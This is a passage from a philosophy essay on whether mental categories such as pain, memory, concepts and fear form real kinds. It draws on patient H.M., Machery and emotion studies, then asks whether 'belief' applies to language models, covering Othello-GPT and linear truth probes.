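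The coarser description can even be more efficient. Shalizi and Moore calculated that, for a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, about 87% of the information in the gas's total energy helps predict its total energy a millisecond later. For the complete molecular state, the figure was only 50%, even over a nanosecond.

### Too many patterns

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks that Dennett's approach lets in far more than he intended. One can write any set of measurements as the sum of any pattern whatever and a remainder:

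> data = pattern A + remainder A = pattern B + remainder B = …

Scientists can find several patterns in the same data. In one set of sea-level measurements, oceanographers find a bulge around the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to variations in its gravity. The sea is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides and currents account for smaller differences. Scientists can also find evidence in what others treat as noise. Astronomers studying starlight had ignored the spectral lines added by ozone in our atmosphere, and Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

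McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are. Everything in the data has some cause, and excluding a pattern because it leaves too much of the data unaccounted for would make reality depend on an arbitrary threshold.

The examples show that one set of data can contain many real patterns, but not that every pattern is real. At least one threshold, the point at which a pattern stops helping, is not arbitrary. If we subtract Dennett's bars from a frame of random dots, the remainder still takes 900 bits to send, just as the frame did. McAllister can still call the bars real in his sense, but then "real" applies as broadly as "property" does on the abundant view, and we would need another word for the patterns that help us predict.

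McAllister has a better argument against relying on short descriptions. Suppose a real cause and a spurious pattern both show up in the results of an experiment. An experimenter could change the other causes at work and get new results that can be described more briefly using the spurious pattern than using the pattern from the real cause. So if a pattern shortens the description of one set of data, that is only fallible evidence that it reflects a real cause.

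The usual remedy is to look for the same thing in other data. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman observes that scientists generally accept something as real when independent kinds of measurement reveal it. For example, the last doubters accepted atoms after very different methods gave matching estimates of their number. Ladyman regards the Game of Life as a misleading model of science partly because its patterns show up in only one kind of data. For pain, a zoologist who had grouped animals by how they guard their wounds could check whether the grouping also helped predict their hormone levels or what they learned from an injury.

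### Different aims, different groupings

Hochstein argues in *Categorizing the Mental* that scientists have varied aims, even within one field. They want to predict, explain, diagnose and teach, and a classification that suits one of these aims may be useless for another. Physicists, for example, treat water as a collection of particles when they study diffusion, but as a continuous fluid when they study how it flows through a pipe. According to Hochstein, many philosophers ignore this variety when they assume that there is one ideally correct way to classify mental states, and that psychologists and neuroscientists should drop any category that doesn't fit it.

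Hochstein makes the same point about brains. No two people's hippocampi, which help store memories, are alike in every detail. A neuroscientist looking for what people's memories have in common ignores most of these differences, while one who wants to know why two people remember differently concentrates on them. Hochstein concludes that there is no single level of detail at which to decide whether two people have the same mechanism.

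Jade, Kim's favourite example of a mere concept, supports Hochstein. Hochstein quotes a 2005 paper by the geologists George Harlow and Sorena Sorensen, who report that jadeite and nephrite typically occur with the same type of rock, and that both form from watery fluids where plates of the Earth's crust converge. Finding out how one mineral formed is therefore some evidence of how the other did. Kim is still right that the chemistry of jadeite is a poor guide to that of nephrite. In the earlier calculation, *s*, the probability that a common cause determines both results, is higher for questions about the origins of jade than for questions about its chemistry.

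Two geologists may seem to disagree about whether jade is a kind, but the disagreement disappears once they say what they are using the grouping for. "Jade is a good category for studying where stones form" and "jade is a poor category for studying molecular structure" can both be true, and true for everyone. Hochstein's examples therefore support the view that there are many real groupings, rather than none.

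A representation can be useful for teaching and still fail both of the proposal's conditions, Induction and Explanation. One of Hochstein's cases is a textbook that represents a nerve cell as an electrical circuit with batteries and resistors. This helps students understand the cell, but it doesn't show that the cell contains batteries. By contrast, engineers can use measurements on water to predict the flow of another fluid with the same density and viscosity. Grouping the two fluids together is therefore justified, even though the engineers treat water as having no parts, which is false. Hochstein also denies that all categories are equally good.

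People cannot choose what will serve their purposes, even though they choose the purposes themselves. Ladyman cites James Clerk Maxwell's definition of a particle as a body so small that, for the purposes of an investigation, one can neglect the distances between its parts. A planet can therefore be a particle in a study of its orbit, but not in a study of its weather. The definition mentions our purposes, but as Ladyman puts it, "the constraint on what is effective in what context comes from the world". For example, classical mechanics would not work for electrons whatever purpose we chose.

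Dennett made a similar point against Richard Rorty, who doubted that the success of everyday psychology shows that it corresponds to anything real. Dennett asked why sailors off Maine do better with a chart of that coast than with a road map of Kansas. The sailors decide whether and where to sail, but their decisions don't change where the rocks are. Astrologers also claim to find patterns in people's lives, but Dennett remarked that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them.

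Two vets may use the word "pain" to group animals differently. One may group them by which drugs will calm them after an injury, and the other by what they will learn to avoid. Neither vet can decide how the animals will respond. If the first grouping separates octopuses from mammals and the second puts them together, both vets may be right, and "pain" may pick out a different real property for each.

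## Three tests from psychology: memory, concepts and emotions

Psychologists have had to decide whether to keep several of their own categories, including memory, concepts and emotions, and they had much better evidence than anyone has about pain in octopuses. As Kim did with jade, we can ask of each category whether learning something about some members tells us about the rest. Kim worried about species with very different brains, but most of the evidence here comes from humans, whose brains he expected to be similar enough for "human pain" to pick out a single property.

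### Patient H.M.

In 1953 William Scoville, a surgeon in Connecticut, removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. The patient, known as H.M., had far fewer seizures afterwards, but he forgot events almost as soon as they happened. His intelligence did not suffer. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) report in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* that his IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 in 1962, when he scored only 64 on a comparable memory scale. He later worked on weekdays for six months, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard, but could not describe the job or the workplace.

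The psychologist Brenda Milner tested whether H.M. could learn through practice. In the best-known test, he had to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. This is hard at first, because the hand tends to go the wrong way at the points. Milner gave him 30 trials over three days and counted how often he strayed outside the outlines. Milner, Squire and Kandel (1998), in *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Study of Memory*, describe a typical learning curve: he improved steadily and kept his gains from one day to the next. At the end he had no idea he had ever done the task before.

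Milner recalled in an abstract for AAAS (2013) that H.M. learned at a normal rate, but she had published no figures for healthy people to compare him with. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) did compare amnesic patients with healthy volunteers. The patients learned mirror tracing as well as the volunteers, kept the skill overnight and could apply it to a new pattern. According to the textbook caption *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, H.M. did seven trials in each session, on three successive days and then after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He still had the skill at the end. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia and 66 without on another motor task, and all 28 also learned it normally.

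H.M. could also learn to recognise things. Milner showed him drawings of objects with most of the lines missing, and gradually filled in the lines until he could name each object. An hour later he made 48% fewer errors on the same drawings, though he did not remember seeing them. Some of the improvement remained after four months.

People and animals with damage to the hippocampus, one of the structures that Scoville partly removed, can still acquire habits. Damage to the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, can produce the opposite result, because it impairs habit learning. If a damaged memory could manage these tasks simply because they need less of the same memory than remembering breakfast does, it would be hard to explain why the caudate matters so much to habits.

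*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* raises a different objection. H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task, so his case doesn't show that a skill involves no knowledge of facts. This objection is fair, but H.M. needed instructions on the first day as well as the third, so they don't explain why he got better.

### One memory or several?

Before Milner's work, many researchers thought that memory was spread throughout the cortex and bound up with perception and intelligence. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, traces how the results from H.M. changed this view. At first, researchers treated motor skills as an exception and assumed that amnesia affected all other memory. Then in 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed print, which is not a motor skill, as well as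 anyone else. They proposed two broad kinds of memory, one for facts and events and the other for skills. Further exceptions later suggested that there were more than two kinds.

Researchers now call conscious memory of facts and events *declarative*. It can be true or false, and it depends on the inner part of the temporal lobes. *Nondeclarative* is only an umbrella term for all other memory. This includes habits, which depend on structures deep in the brain; simple conditioned reflexes, some of which depend on the cerebellum; and learned fear, which depends on the amygdala.

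So a finding about one sort of memory can be a poor guide to another. If we had known only that Scoville's operation left H.M. unable to remember new people, we might have wrongly predicted that he could not learn to draw in a mirror. "Memory" fails the Induction condition for this question, much as "jade" does for questions about chemistry.

Kim proposed to divide mental kinds by species or physical structure, but memory divides within a single human brain, and some of the resulting groups also include other species. When Scoville performed his operation on monkeys, they could still learn tasks that H.M. could not, and for years some researchers doubted either the findings in humans or the comparison between species. The confusion arose because monkeys and people can learn what looks like the same task in different ways. Over hundreds of trials, a monkey learns as a habit which of two objects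 to choose. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin gave monkeys with similar damage a task that required them to recognise an object they had seen only once, and they failed it badly.

Once researchers had separated these kinds of memory, they could generalise across species much more successfully. H.M. remembered his early life well, and other patients with similar damage also lost recent memories but kept older ones. To check whether this held for animals, experimenters trained mice, rats, rabbits and monkeys at various times before damaging the hippocampal region. In seven of the eight experiments that Milner and colleagues list in their 1998 review, the animals had lost what they learned recently but retained what they learned earlier. The vulnerable period lasted from a few days to about a month in the animals, compared with months or years in people. (In the eighth experiment, the animals did too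 badly throughout to show a difference.)

A psychologist who had studied only "human memory" and "rat memory" would have missed this. But Kim can point out that mammals share the relevant brain structures, so declarative memory in mammals has something like a common mechanism. The experiments show that memory should not be classified by species, but they do not show that groups with different mechanisms can support the same generalisations.

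Some findings about nerve cells apply to very different kinds of memory. Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed at the end of the nineteenth century that animals learn by strengthening the connections between existing nerve cells. Later experiments on sea slugs, flies and mice found that long-lasting memories of quite different sorts generally require cells to make new proteins, while brief ones do not. This applies to both declarative and nondeclarative memory, and to animals with and without a hippocampus. It is more informative than the reason Milner and her co-authors give for calling H.M.'s improvement "memory", which is that his performance changed as a result of experience. That is true of every kind of memory, but only because it is roughly what the word means. Memory is therefore a poor category for predicting the effects of brain damage but a fairly good one for studying how nerve cells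 store what an animal has learned.

### Remembering an event

Declarative memory may itself need dividing into *episodic* memory, which is memory of particular events, such as a visit to the dentist, and *semantic* memory, which is general knowledge, such as what dentists do. H.M. was very poor at acquiring either, but he picked up a little general knowledge after the operation. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a coin and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, though he could say nothing about the event. He could also draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years.

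His older memories are harder to interpret. When researchers interviewed him in his seventies, he could state facts about his childhood but could not describe a single event from it. Some of them concluded that remembering events always requires the structures he had lost, while remembering facts eventually does not. Squire is cautious about this because scans from 2002 and 2003 showed new damage in H.M.'s brain, and because H.M. may still have had memories of childhood events after the operation but lost them because he couldn't refresh them. Two other patients with even worse amnesia recalled events from their distant past well. Brain damage therefore provides much weaker evidence for separating episodic from semantic memory than for separating both from skills.

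A psychologist could still have other grounds for treating episodic memory as a kind. Khalidi argues in *Cognitive Kinds* that a psychological category can be valid without coinciding with a neural structure or process, and that the features of a kind can lie in its relations to other things. Episodic memory is a good candidate for such a kind. A woman who remembers a day at the beach and a man who vividly imagines one may have similar brain activity, but only her state was caused in part by a day at the beach, which is why only she can tell us whether it rained. If this is what makes episodic memory a kind, a neuroscientist who examined only the two brains, as would be natural on Kim's approach, might not find the difference.

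### Machery on concepts

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Edouard Machery (2009) argues that no single theory covers all concepts, although psychologists' long search for one makes concepts look more unified than memories. He uses "concept of dogs" to mean a body of information about dogs that we keep in long-term memory and use by default when we sort things, reason or understand speech. For instance, when we read that a cheetah can outrun a man, we don't think of a cheetah that is one day old or has arthritis, because other information about cheetahs comes to mind first.

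Machery's conclusion concerns only the psychologists' sense of "concept", which is different from the sense in which Kim said that pain might be a mere concept. Philosophers usually mean whatever enables a person to have thoughts about dogs at all, and Machery thinks that they and the psychologists have often argued without realizing they meant different things.

His argument has five main steps:

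A natural kind is a class whose members share many scientifically important features because of one or more causal mechanisms. Psychologists' experiments are evidence for three sorts of concept: prototypes, exemplars and theories. These contain different sorts of knowledge, are used in different processes and probably arise in different ways, so concepts do not form a natural kind. Scientists should drop a term that fails to pick out a natural kind, unless keeping it clearly does more good than harm.

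A *prototype* of dogs is statistical information about what dogs are typically like. *Exemplars* are memories of particular dogs, such as Fido and Rover. A *theory* of dogs is knowledge of causes and functions, such as why dogs pant. Machery claims that most of us have all three for most of the things we think about, and so have several concepts of dogs rather than one. Each can lead us to judge that an animal is a dog, through a different process.

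The evidence for the second step comes from experiments in which people behave as we would expect if they were using one of the three and not the others. In many tasks, people are more willing to extend a fact to a whole group from its typical members than from its atypical ones, which suggests that they are using prototypes or exemplars. But landscapers, taxonomists and park workers, when asked to draw conclusions about trees, often ignored how typical a tree was and reasoned about possible causes. People also seem to rely on exemplars when they know little about a group or when its members have little visibly in common, and on theories when they reason aloud.

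If Machery is right, psychologists have misread some of their own results. They used to count a finding as evidence against prototypes if exemplars explained it well and prototypes explained it badly. That inference works only if a single theory has to cover all concepts. If there are three kinds of concept, both theories can be right about different cases, and the interesting question is what makes a person use one kind rather than another. Machery complains that hardly anyone had studied this.

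Machery's fifth step is a practical proposal. He thinks psychologists would do better research if they used the words "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory" instead of "concept". When they need to talk about all three, they can say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition", which is clumsy, but he thinks it is less likely to make anyone look for a nature that all three share. His proposal does not depend on there being no concepts. Many eliminativists argue that nothing fits the definition of "belief", for example, and conclude that there are no beliefs, but Machery thinks such arguments get stuck in disputes about how words refer.

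### Do the three belong together?

The most obvious reply is that all three are bodies of knowledge in long-term memory that we use in higher cognition. Machery answers that he used this shared feature to pick out concepts in the first place, so nobody discovered it by studying them. His answer is a good one, and it relies on the same test that the proposal about usefulness applies to pain, which is whether we learn anything from the category beyond its definition.

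Other psychologists accept that there are three bodies of knowledge but regard them as parts of one concept. Machery answers them with a test for counting concepts. He says that two pieces of information belong to different concepts if retrieving one doesn't make it easier to retrieve the other, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person treats neither as correcting the other. Most of us associate grandmothers with grey hair, but we accept that a young-looking woman whose daughter has a child is a grandmother. We let one belief correct the other, so both can belong to a single concept.

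Machery and Selja Seppälä tested for the other sort of conflict by asking people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Between 20% and 80% of people, depending on the pair, accepted both. Machery suggests that they used a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other, though he allows that there are other explanations. The result is weak evidence for counting three concepts instead of one, because a simpler explanation is that "fruit" has a botanical sense and a culinary one. Somebody who knows both senses can accept both sentences without having two concepts of tomatoes, and the phrase "in a sense" is likely to make people look for a second meaning.

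We can doubt that concepts form a kind whether we count prototypes, exemplars and theories as three concepts or as parts of one. A car is one thing with an engine and seats, but we don't expect to learn about engines by studying seats. A better reply to Machery would be to find something that depends on how the three work together. Machery himself mentions a candidate. He thinks that when people combine concepts, a single process uses all three. If he is right, anyone studying how we understand an unfamiliar phrase such as "prison garden" has a reason to group them together.

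In his reply to Machery, *Concept Talk Cannot Be Avoided* (2010), the psychologist James Hampton argued that the mind closely integrates the three systems and that researchers need the notion of a concept to study how. Another commentator, the philosopher Elisabetta Lalumera, argued in *Concepts are a Functional Kind* (2010) that a shared function is enough to make concepts a kind and gives the simplest account of Machery's own evidence. Hampton's reply seems stronger to me because it suggests where to look for further predictions, while Lalumera's leaves open what else we can predict from the shared function. If what people learn in one form regularly changes what they do with the others, findings about one will be some guide to the others. If the three mostly work separately, psychologists could drop the word "concept" and lose little.

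### Fear without a fingerprint

A dispute about emotions gave Machery his model for dropping a term. In 1997, Paul Griffiths argued that emotions do not form a natural kind, since quick reactions such as fright differ too much from states such as guilt. Dominic Murphy and Stephen Stich built on his work to propose that psychologists drop the word "emotion". Narrower categories such as fear and anger might still be sound. The terms "fear" and "anger" are closer to "pain" than "emotion" is, and the body and the brain are a natural place to look for what unites all cases of fear.

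Erika Siegel and colleagues, in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), combined the results of 202 studies in which researchers induced emotions in the laboratory and measured responses such as heart rate and sweating. These measures often changed when people felt an emotion, but the pattern of average changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and studies of the same emotion often differed considerably. Kristen Lindquist and colleagues combined brain-imaging studies in *The Brain Basis of Emotion* (2012) and found little evidence that any emotion corresponds consistently and specifically to its own brain region. The amygdala, which many people think of as the brain's fear centre, was also active during other emotions.

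Neither result is surprising, because frightened people behave in different ways. A passenger who is afraid of flying sits still and grips the armrests, while a hiker who is afraid of a bear may run, so their hearts have different work to do. Averages over whole brain regions could also hide a pattern spread across many of them, and some researchers have used computers to look for such patterns. Tor Wager and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, trained a model on the results of 148 imaging studies of five emotions. The model identified the emotion in about two thirds of cases, compared with about a fifth by guessing.

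This is good evidence that brain activity carries information about which emotion a person feels. It's weaker evidence that all cases of fear have something in common, as an invented example shows. Suppose that there are 25 signs, and that each is present in 60% of cases of fear and 40% of cases of anger, independently of the others. If the two emotions are equally common, a computer that counts the signs and answers "fear" when it finds at least 13 will be right about 85% of the time. But no sign is present in all cases of fear, and seeing one sign hardly helps us predict another:

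> P(second sign, given first sign) = (½ × 0.6² + ½ × 0.4²) / ½ = 0.52

Without seeing the first sign, we would have put the chance of the second at 0.5. The computer does well because it adds up many weak clues, but a scientist who found one of them in a patient would learn almost nothing about the rest.

A better test is to train the computer on one sort of fear and see whether it recognises another. Yiyu Wang, Philip Kragel and Ajay Satpute (2024) did this in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*. They scanned 21 people's brains while showing them short videos of spiders, heights and tense social encounters, and asked how afraid each video made them. Activity in many brain regions predicted how much fear people reported, but in the great majority of those regions the pattern depended on the situation. Patterns that predicted fear of spiders were usually little help in predicting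 fear of heights. With only 21 people, the study could have missed weaker patterns common to all three situations. Even so, the result is close to what Kim said about jade, and it was found within a single species.

"Fear" can still be a useful category for other purposes. If we know that someone is afraid of heights, we can predict that she will avoid balconies, pay more for a room on the ground floor and be relieved when the lift goes down. We can make similar predictions about someone afraid of spiders. These regularities in how people respond to what they fear might hold even if no bodily or neural pattern accompanied all cases. But we partly identify fear by such behaviour, so only some of these predictions count as discoveries.

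### Splitting, dropping and keeping

Scientists divided memory into kinds that proved more useful than the original category, but they also kept the old word. Machery wants to drop "concept", but whether psychologists should do so depends on how closely the three sorts of knowledge work together. If "fear" survives, it will be as a loose grouping that helps predict what people will avoid but is much less useful for predicting what happens inside them.

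This evidence supports Kim more than Block's optimism about shared design might suggest. Even among humans, an ordinary mental word can cover things so different that a finding about some is no guide to others. But the same evidence also raises a problem for Kim's fallback position. He was willing to give up pain in general because he thought he could keep human pain. If human fear is as varied as Wang and her colleagues found, "human fear" may be too broad, just as "fear" is, and Kim would have to settle for fear of spiders in people, or something even narrower.

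The usefulness proposal explains the results more fully because it doesn't fix in advance where to divide a category. Machery separated prototypes from exemplars by the information they contain and the processes that use it, without first identifying the neurons involved. Researchers separated declarative memory from habits partly by location in the brain, but then extended declarative memory to rats because the same generalisations held. Both decisions depended on what researchers could predict or explain with the new groups. The proposal can also count against a category, as it does for "memory" when we want to predict what an operation will destroy, so it doesn't justify every term psychologists use.

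However, Machery's fifth step includes a consideration that the proposal has to leave out. He would let psychologists keep a word that picks out no natural kind if it made communication much easier. That may be sensible advice for a journal editor, but a word that makes communication easier could still group things that have little in common. These studies also don't settle the octopus case that started the argument. Apart from the experiments on how nerve cells store memories, they compare people with other people or with other mammals. An octopus's brain is far less like ours than a rat's is, so what we learn from rats about which categories survive may not hold for octopuses.

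## "Belief" and "goal" applied to AI systems

An octopus's brain is very different from ours, but both of us evolved to avoid injury. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no body to injure. It takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and revises them in a series of steps called layers. These temporary numbers, called *activations*, depend on the input and on a set of fixed numbers called *weights*. Engineers first set the weights by training the model to predict huge amounts of existing text. They then usually *fine-tune* it, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights so that it gets higher ratings.

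When people say that an AI system believes that Paris is in France, or wants to please its users, they could mean any of three things. The *prediction claim* is that treating the system as a believer helps us predict what it will do. The *inner-role claim* is that something inside the system functions as a belief. The *same-kind claim* is that this inner state is the same kind of state as human belief, so that findings about people's beliefs are some guide to the system's.

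Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third. Kim could say that humans and machines both have states that function as beliefs, but that the word "belief" picks out no property they share, as he said of pain in humans and Martians. As with pain, the test is how far findings about belief in one setting hold in another, and how far findings about people hold for machines.

### Who defends which claim

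Interpretationists, such as Dennett with his intentional stance, think that if attributing beliefs to a system predicts its behavior, that is enough for it to have beliefs. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe the view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, adopts the method but not the conclusion. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this avoids the interesting problem because it leaves out whether the system has experiences.

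Quasi-beliefs let us discuss a chatbot's behaviour without first settling what a mind is, but very simple systems can have them too. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, allows that even a thermostat has, in a suitably broad sense, a goal of 70 degrees and a state that represents the temperature as 60. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Dennett defends interpretationism by holding that a system has beliefs only if mentioning them explains it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat fails this test because we can explain it perfectly well by describing its sensor and switch.

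The inner-role claim has more cautious supporters. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether these states amount to beliefs and desires. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out what a belief inside a model would have to be like and leave open whether any model has one. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that models represent the world, and argue that only some models have beliefs.

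Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make a bolder case for *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files in which it records observations, plans and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether the townspeople have beliefs under each of the main theories of belief.

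| Theory | What a belief requires | Does a language agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and reason as if something were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of the belief | Yes |
| Representationalism | An inner item with the right content and causal powers | Yes, a sentence in its memory file |
| Wide dispositionalism | Dispositions to have conscious experiences as well | Only as a borderline case, if it is not conscious |
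| Psychofunctionalism | The role that the science of human cognition gives to belief | Perhaps not |

Most of the theories imply that language agents have beliefs, but psychofunctionalism, in the last row, matters most for the same-kind claim. A theory that requires only suitable behaviour, or a sentence with suitable effects, counts a language agent as a believer without implying that it resembles us in any further way. Psychofunctionalism requires that further resemblance. If a language agent met its standard, many findings about human belief would also apply to the agent, but this is the standard it is most likely to fail. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the usual complaint that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic, since it might exclude intelligent aliens too. That is a good reason not to use it to decide who has beliefs, but it doesn't show that findings about human psychology would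 apply to those aliens.

### Can a text predictor represent anything?

Some sceptics reject the inner-role claim because they doubt that a language model has any states about the world, let alone beliefs. Emily Bender and her co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots". They argued that training rewards a model for predicting words, so we have no reason to think it does more than reproduce patterns of words.

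Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for knowing the truth, but knowing some truths helped them do so. Similarly, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook.

Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier imagined a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages without having seen a tree. Then an islander writes that she has invented a catapult. Bender and Koller think that the octopus cannot know what she is talking about, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus. They suggest that it might work out what sort of world would produce such messages, as physicists inferred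 that atoms exist, but they admit that there is little direct evidence that language models do this. They also note that some newer models take in images as well as text.

The best evidence against the parrot view comes from a small model called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules, and it learned to produce legal moves. They could then read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, they altered the activations to represent a white piece in place of a black one. The model produced moves that suited the altered board, so it was using the information.

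Othello-GPT had not simply memorised games. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. In one experiment, the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, and the model did equally well when they tested it on those games.

This doesn't answer every sceptic. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's words have meaning only if she has the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them, although people can still learn truths from what the models produce. One could accept this argument and still think Othello-GPT represents a board. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and a state that tracks the board falls well short of a belief about France.

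### Four conditions on a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. If you would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows, you probably think rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and change any number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look inside for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that affects what the model goes on to write. They set four conditions, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

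The first is *accuracy*. The marks should mostly be right on questions where we know the answer and can expect the model to know it too, because beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success, and false beliefs would rarely do that. This rules out testing on disputed questions, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, though these are often the questions where we most want to know what a model believes.

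The second, *coherence*, is that the marks should fit together. If they are probabilities, for instance, they should obey rules such as these:

> P(A) + P(not A) = 1
>
> P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same mark. We can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

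*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the marks work for every subject. A method learned from sentences about cities, for example, should also work for sentences about numbers. This is projectibility applied to the inside of a model. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic condition, because a model might track the truth differently for each subject, leaving us no practical way to find out what it believes about a new one. They add that better tools might reveal a uniformity we can't detect with present ones. A failure to find uniformity may therefore be due to our tools, which makes it weaker evidence than finding uniformity would be.

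The last condition, *use*, requires the marks to affect the output in the way that beliefs should. Suppose we ask a model what to take out in the rain, and it recommends an umbrella. We then change its activations so that they mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends a newspaper, the mark affected its answer. But use is hard to test in general, because what a believer does also depends on what it wants. For example, a system could use true beliefs to inform us or to deceive us.

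Hofweber and colleagues would add that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it. In a model that has only learned to predict text, the internal states are supposed to help with prediction, and a false but simpler picture of the world might do that better. On their view, such a model therefore has no beliefs. Fine-tuning can change this, because people who rate answers may reward truthful ones, and truth then becomes the standard for the states that produce those answers.

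The distinction is reasonable, but it has an odd consequence for projection. Suppose two models have identical weights, one from training that rewarded truth and the other by chance. On this view only the first might have beliefs, yet both would give the same answers with the same probabilities, and anything we learned about how one behaves would hold for the other. A model's history is more useful as evidence of how it will behave. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, so we might expect a fine-tuned model to be least reliable where its raters were commonly mistaken.

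### Probes and the word "not"

Researchers usually look for marks of truth with a *probe*, a small separate program that reads a model's activations but not the sentence that produced them. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, and the researchers find the w's and b by training the probe on sentences they have labelled true or false. If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the sentence as true.

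In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified true and false sentences with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This happened even when the probes had seen some negated sentences in training.

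An invented example with two activations shows how this can happen. The first, h₁, is +1 if the two places in a sentence belong together and −1 if they don't. The second, h₂, is +1 if the sentence contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't.

| Sentence | h₁ | h₂ | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | No |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | +1 | No |
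| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | +1 | Yes |

A probe trained on the first two sentences can get both right by using h₁ as its score, but it will then get the other two wrong. It has learned which places go together, which coincides with truth only in sentences without "not". Kim's geologists made the same mistake when all their samples of jade were jadeite.

Training the probe on all four sentences wouldn't help. The scores of the two true sentences add up to 2b, because everything else cancels out, and so do the scores of the two false ones. To classify all four correctly, the probe would need the first total to be above zero and the second below it, which is impossible because they are equal. The model could still have a mark for truth, though. If it multiplied the two activations in a later layer, a probe would succeed there, because −h₁h₂ is +1 for exactly the true sentences. Samuel Marks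 and Max Tegmark found that probes work better in later layers when sentences are logically more complex.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different method, which looks for coherent marks and so doesn't need labelled sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein found that it was fragile too. They argue that too many things are coherent. For example, a model might be tracking what most Westerners believe, which is a fairly coherent set of claims but not the same as the truth.

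Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity. The pattern that separated true from false sentences about cities could differ between positive and negative sentences. But they could alter the activations that seemed to carry truth and test whether a model got worse at telling true statements from false ones, which is the right kind of test for whether the model uses those activations.

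Even a perfect truth probe would find only a system's beliefs, not its goals. Chalmers stresses that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may be predicting one or trying to cause one. He wants researchers to build a *thought logger*, which would list a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change, but he expects this to take decades. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* expresses doubt that researchers can identify beliefs, desires or intentions from a system's internals alone, even in standard cases.

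### One number behind many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a more behavioural approach. If a model believes something to a certain degree, that same degree of belief should show up in everything it does involving the subject. The researchers therefore asked a model many different questions about each of many cases, then tested whether a single hidden number for each case was enough to reconstruct the answers.

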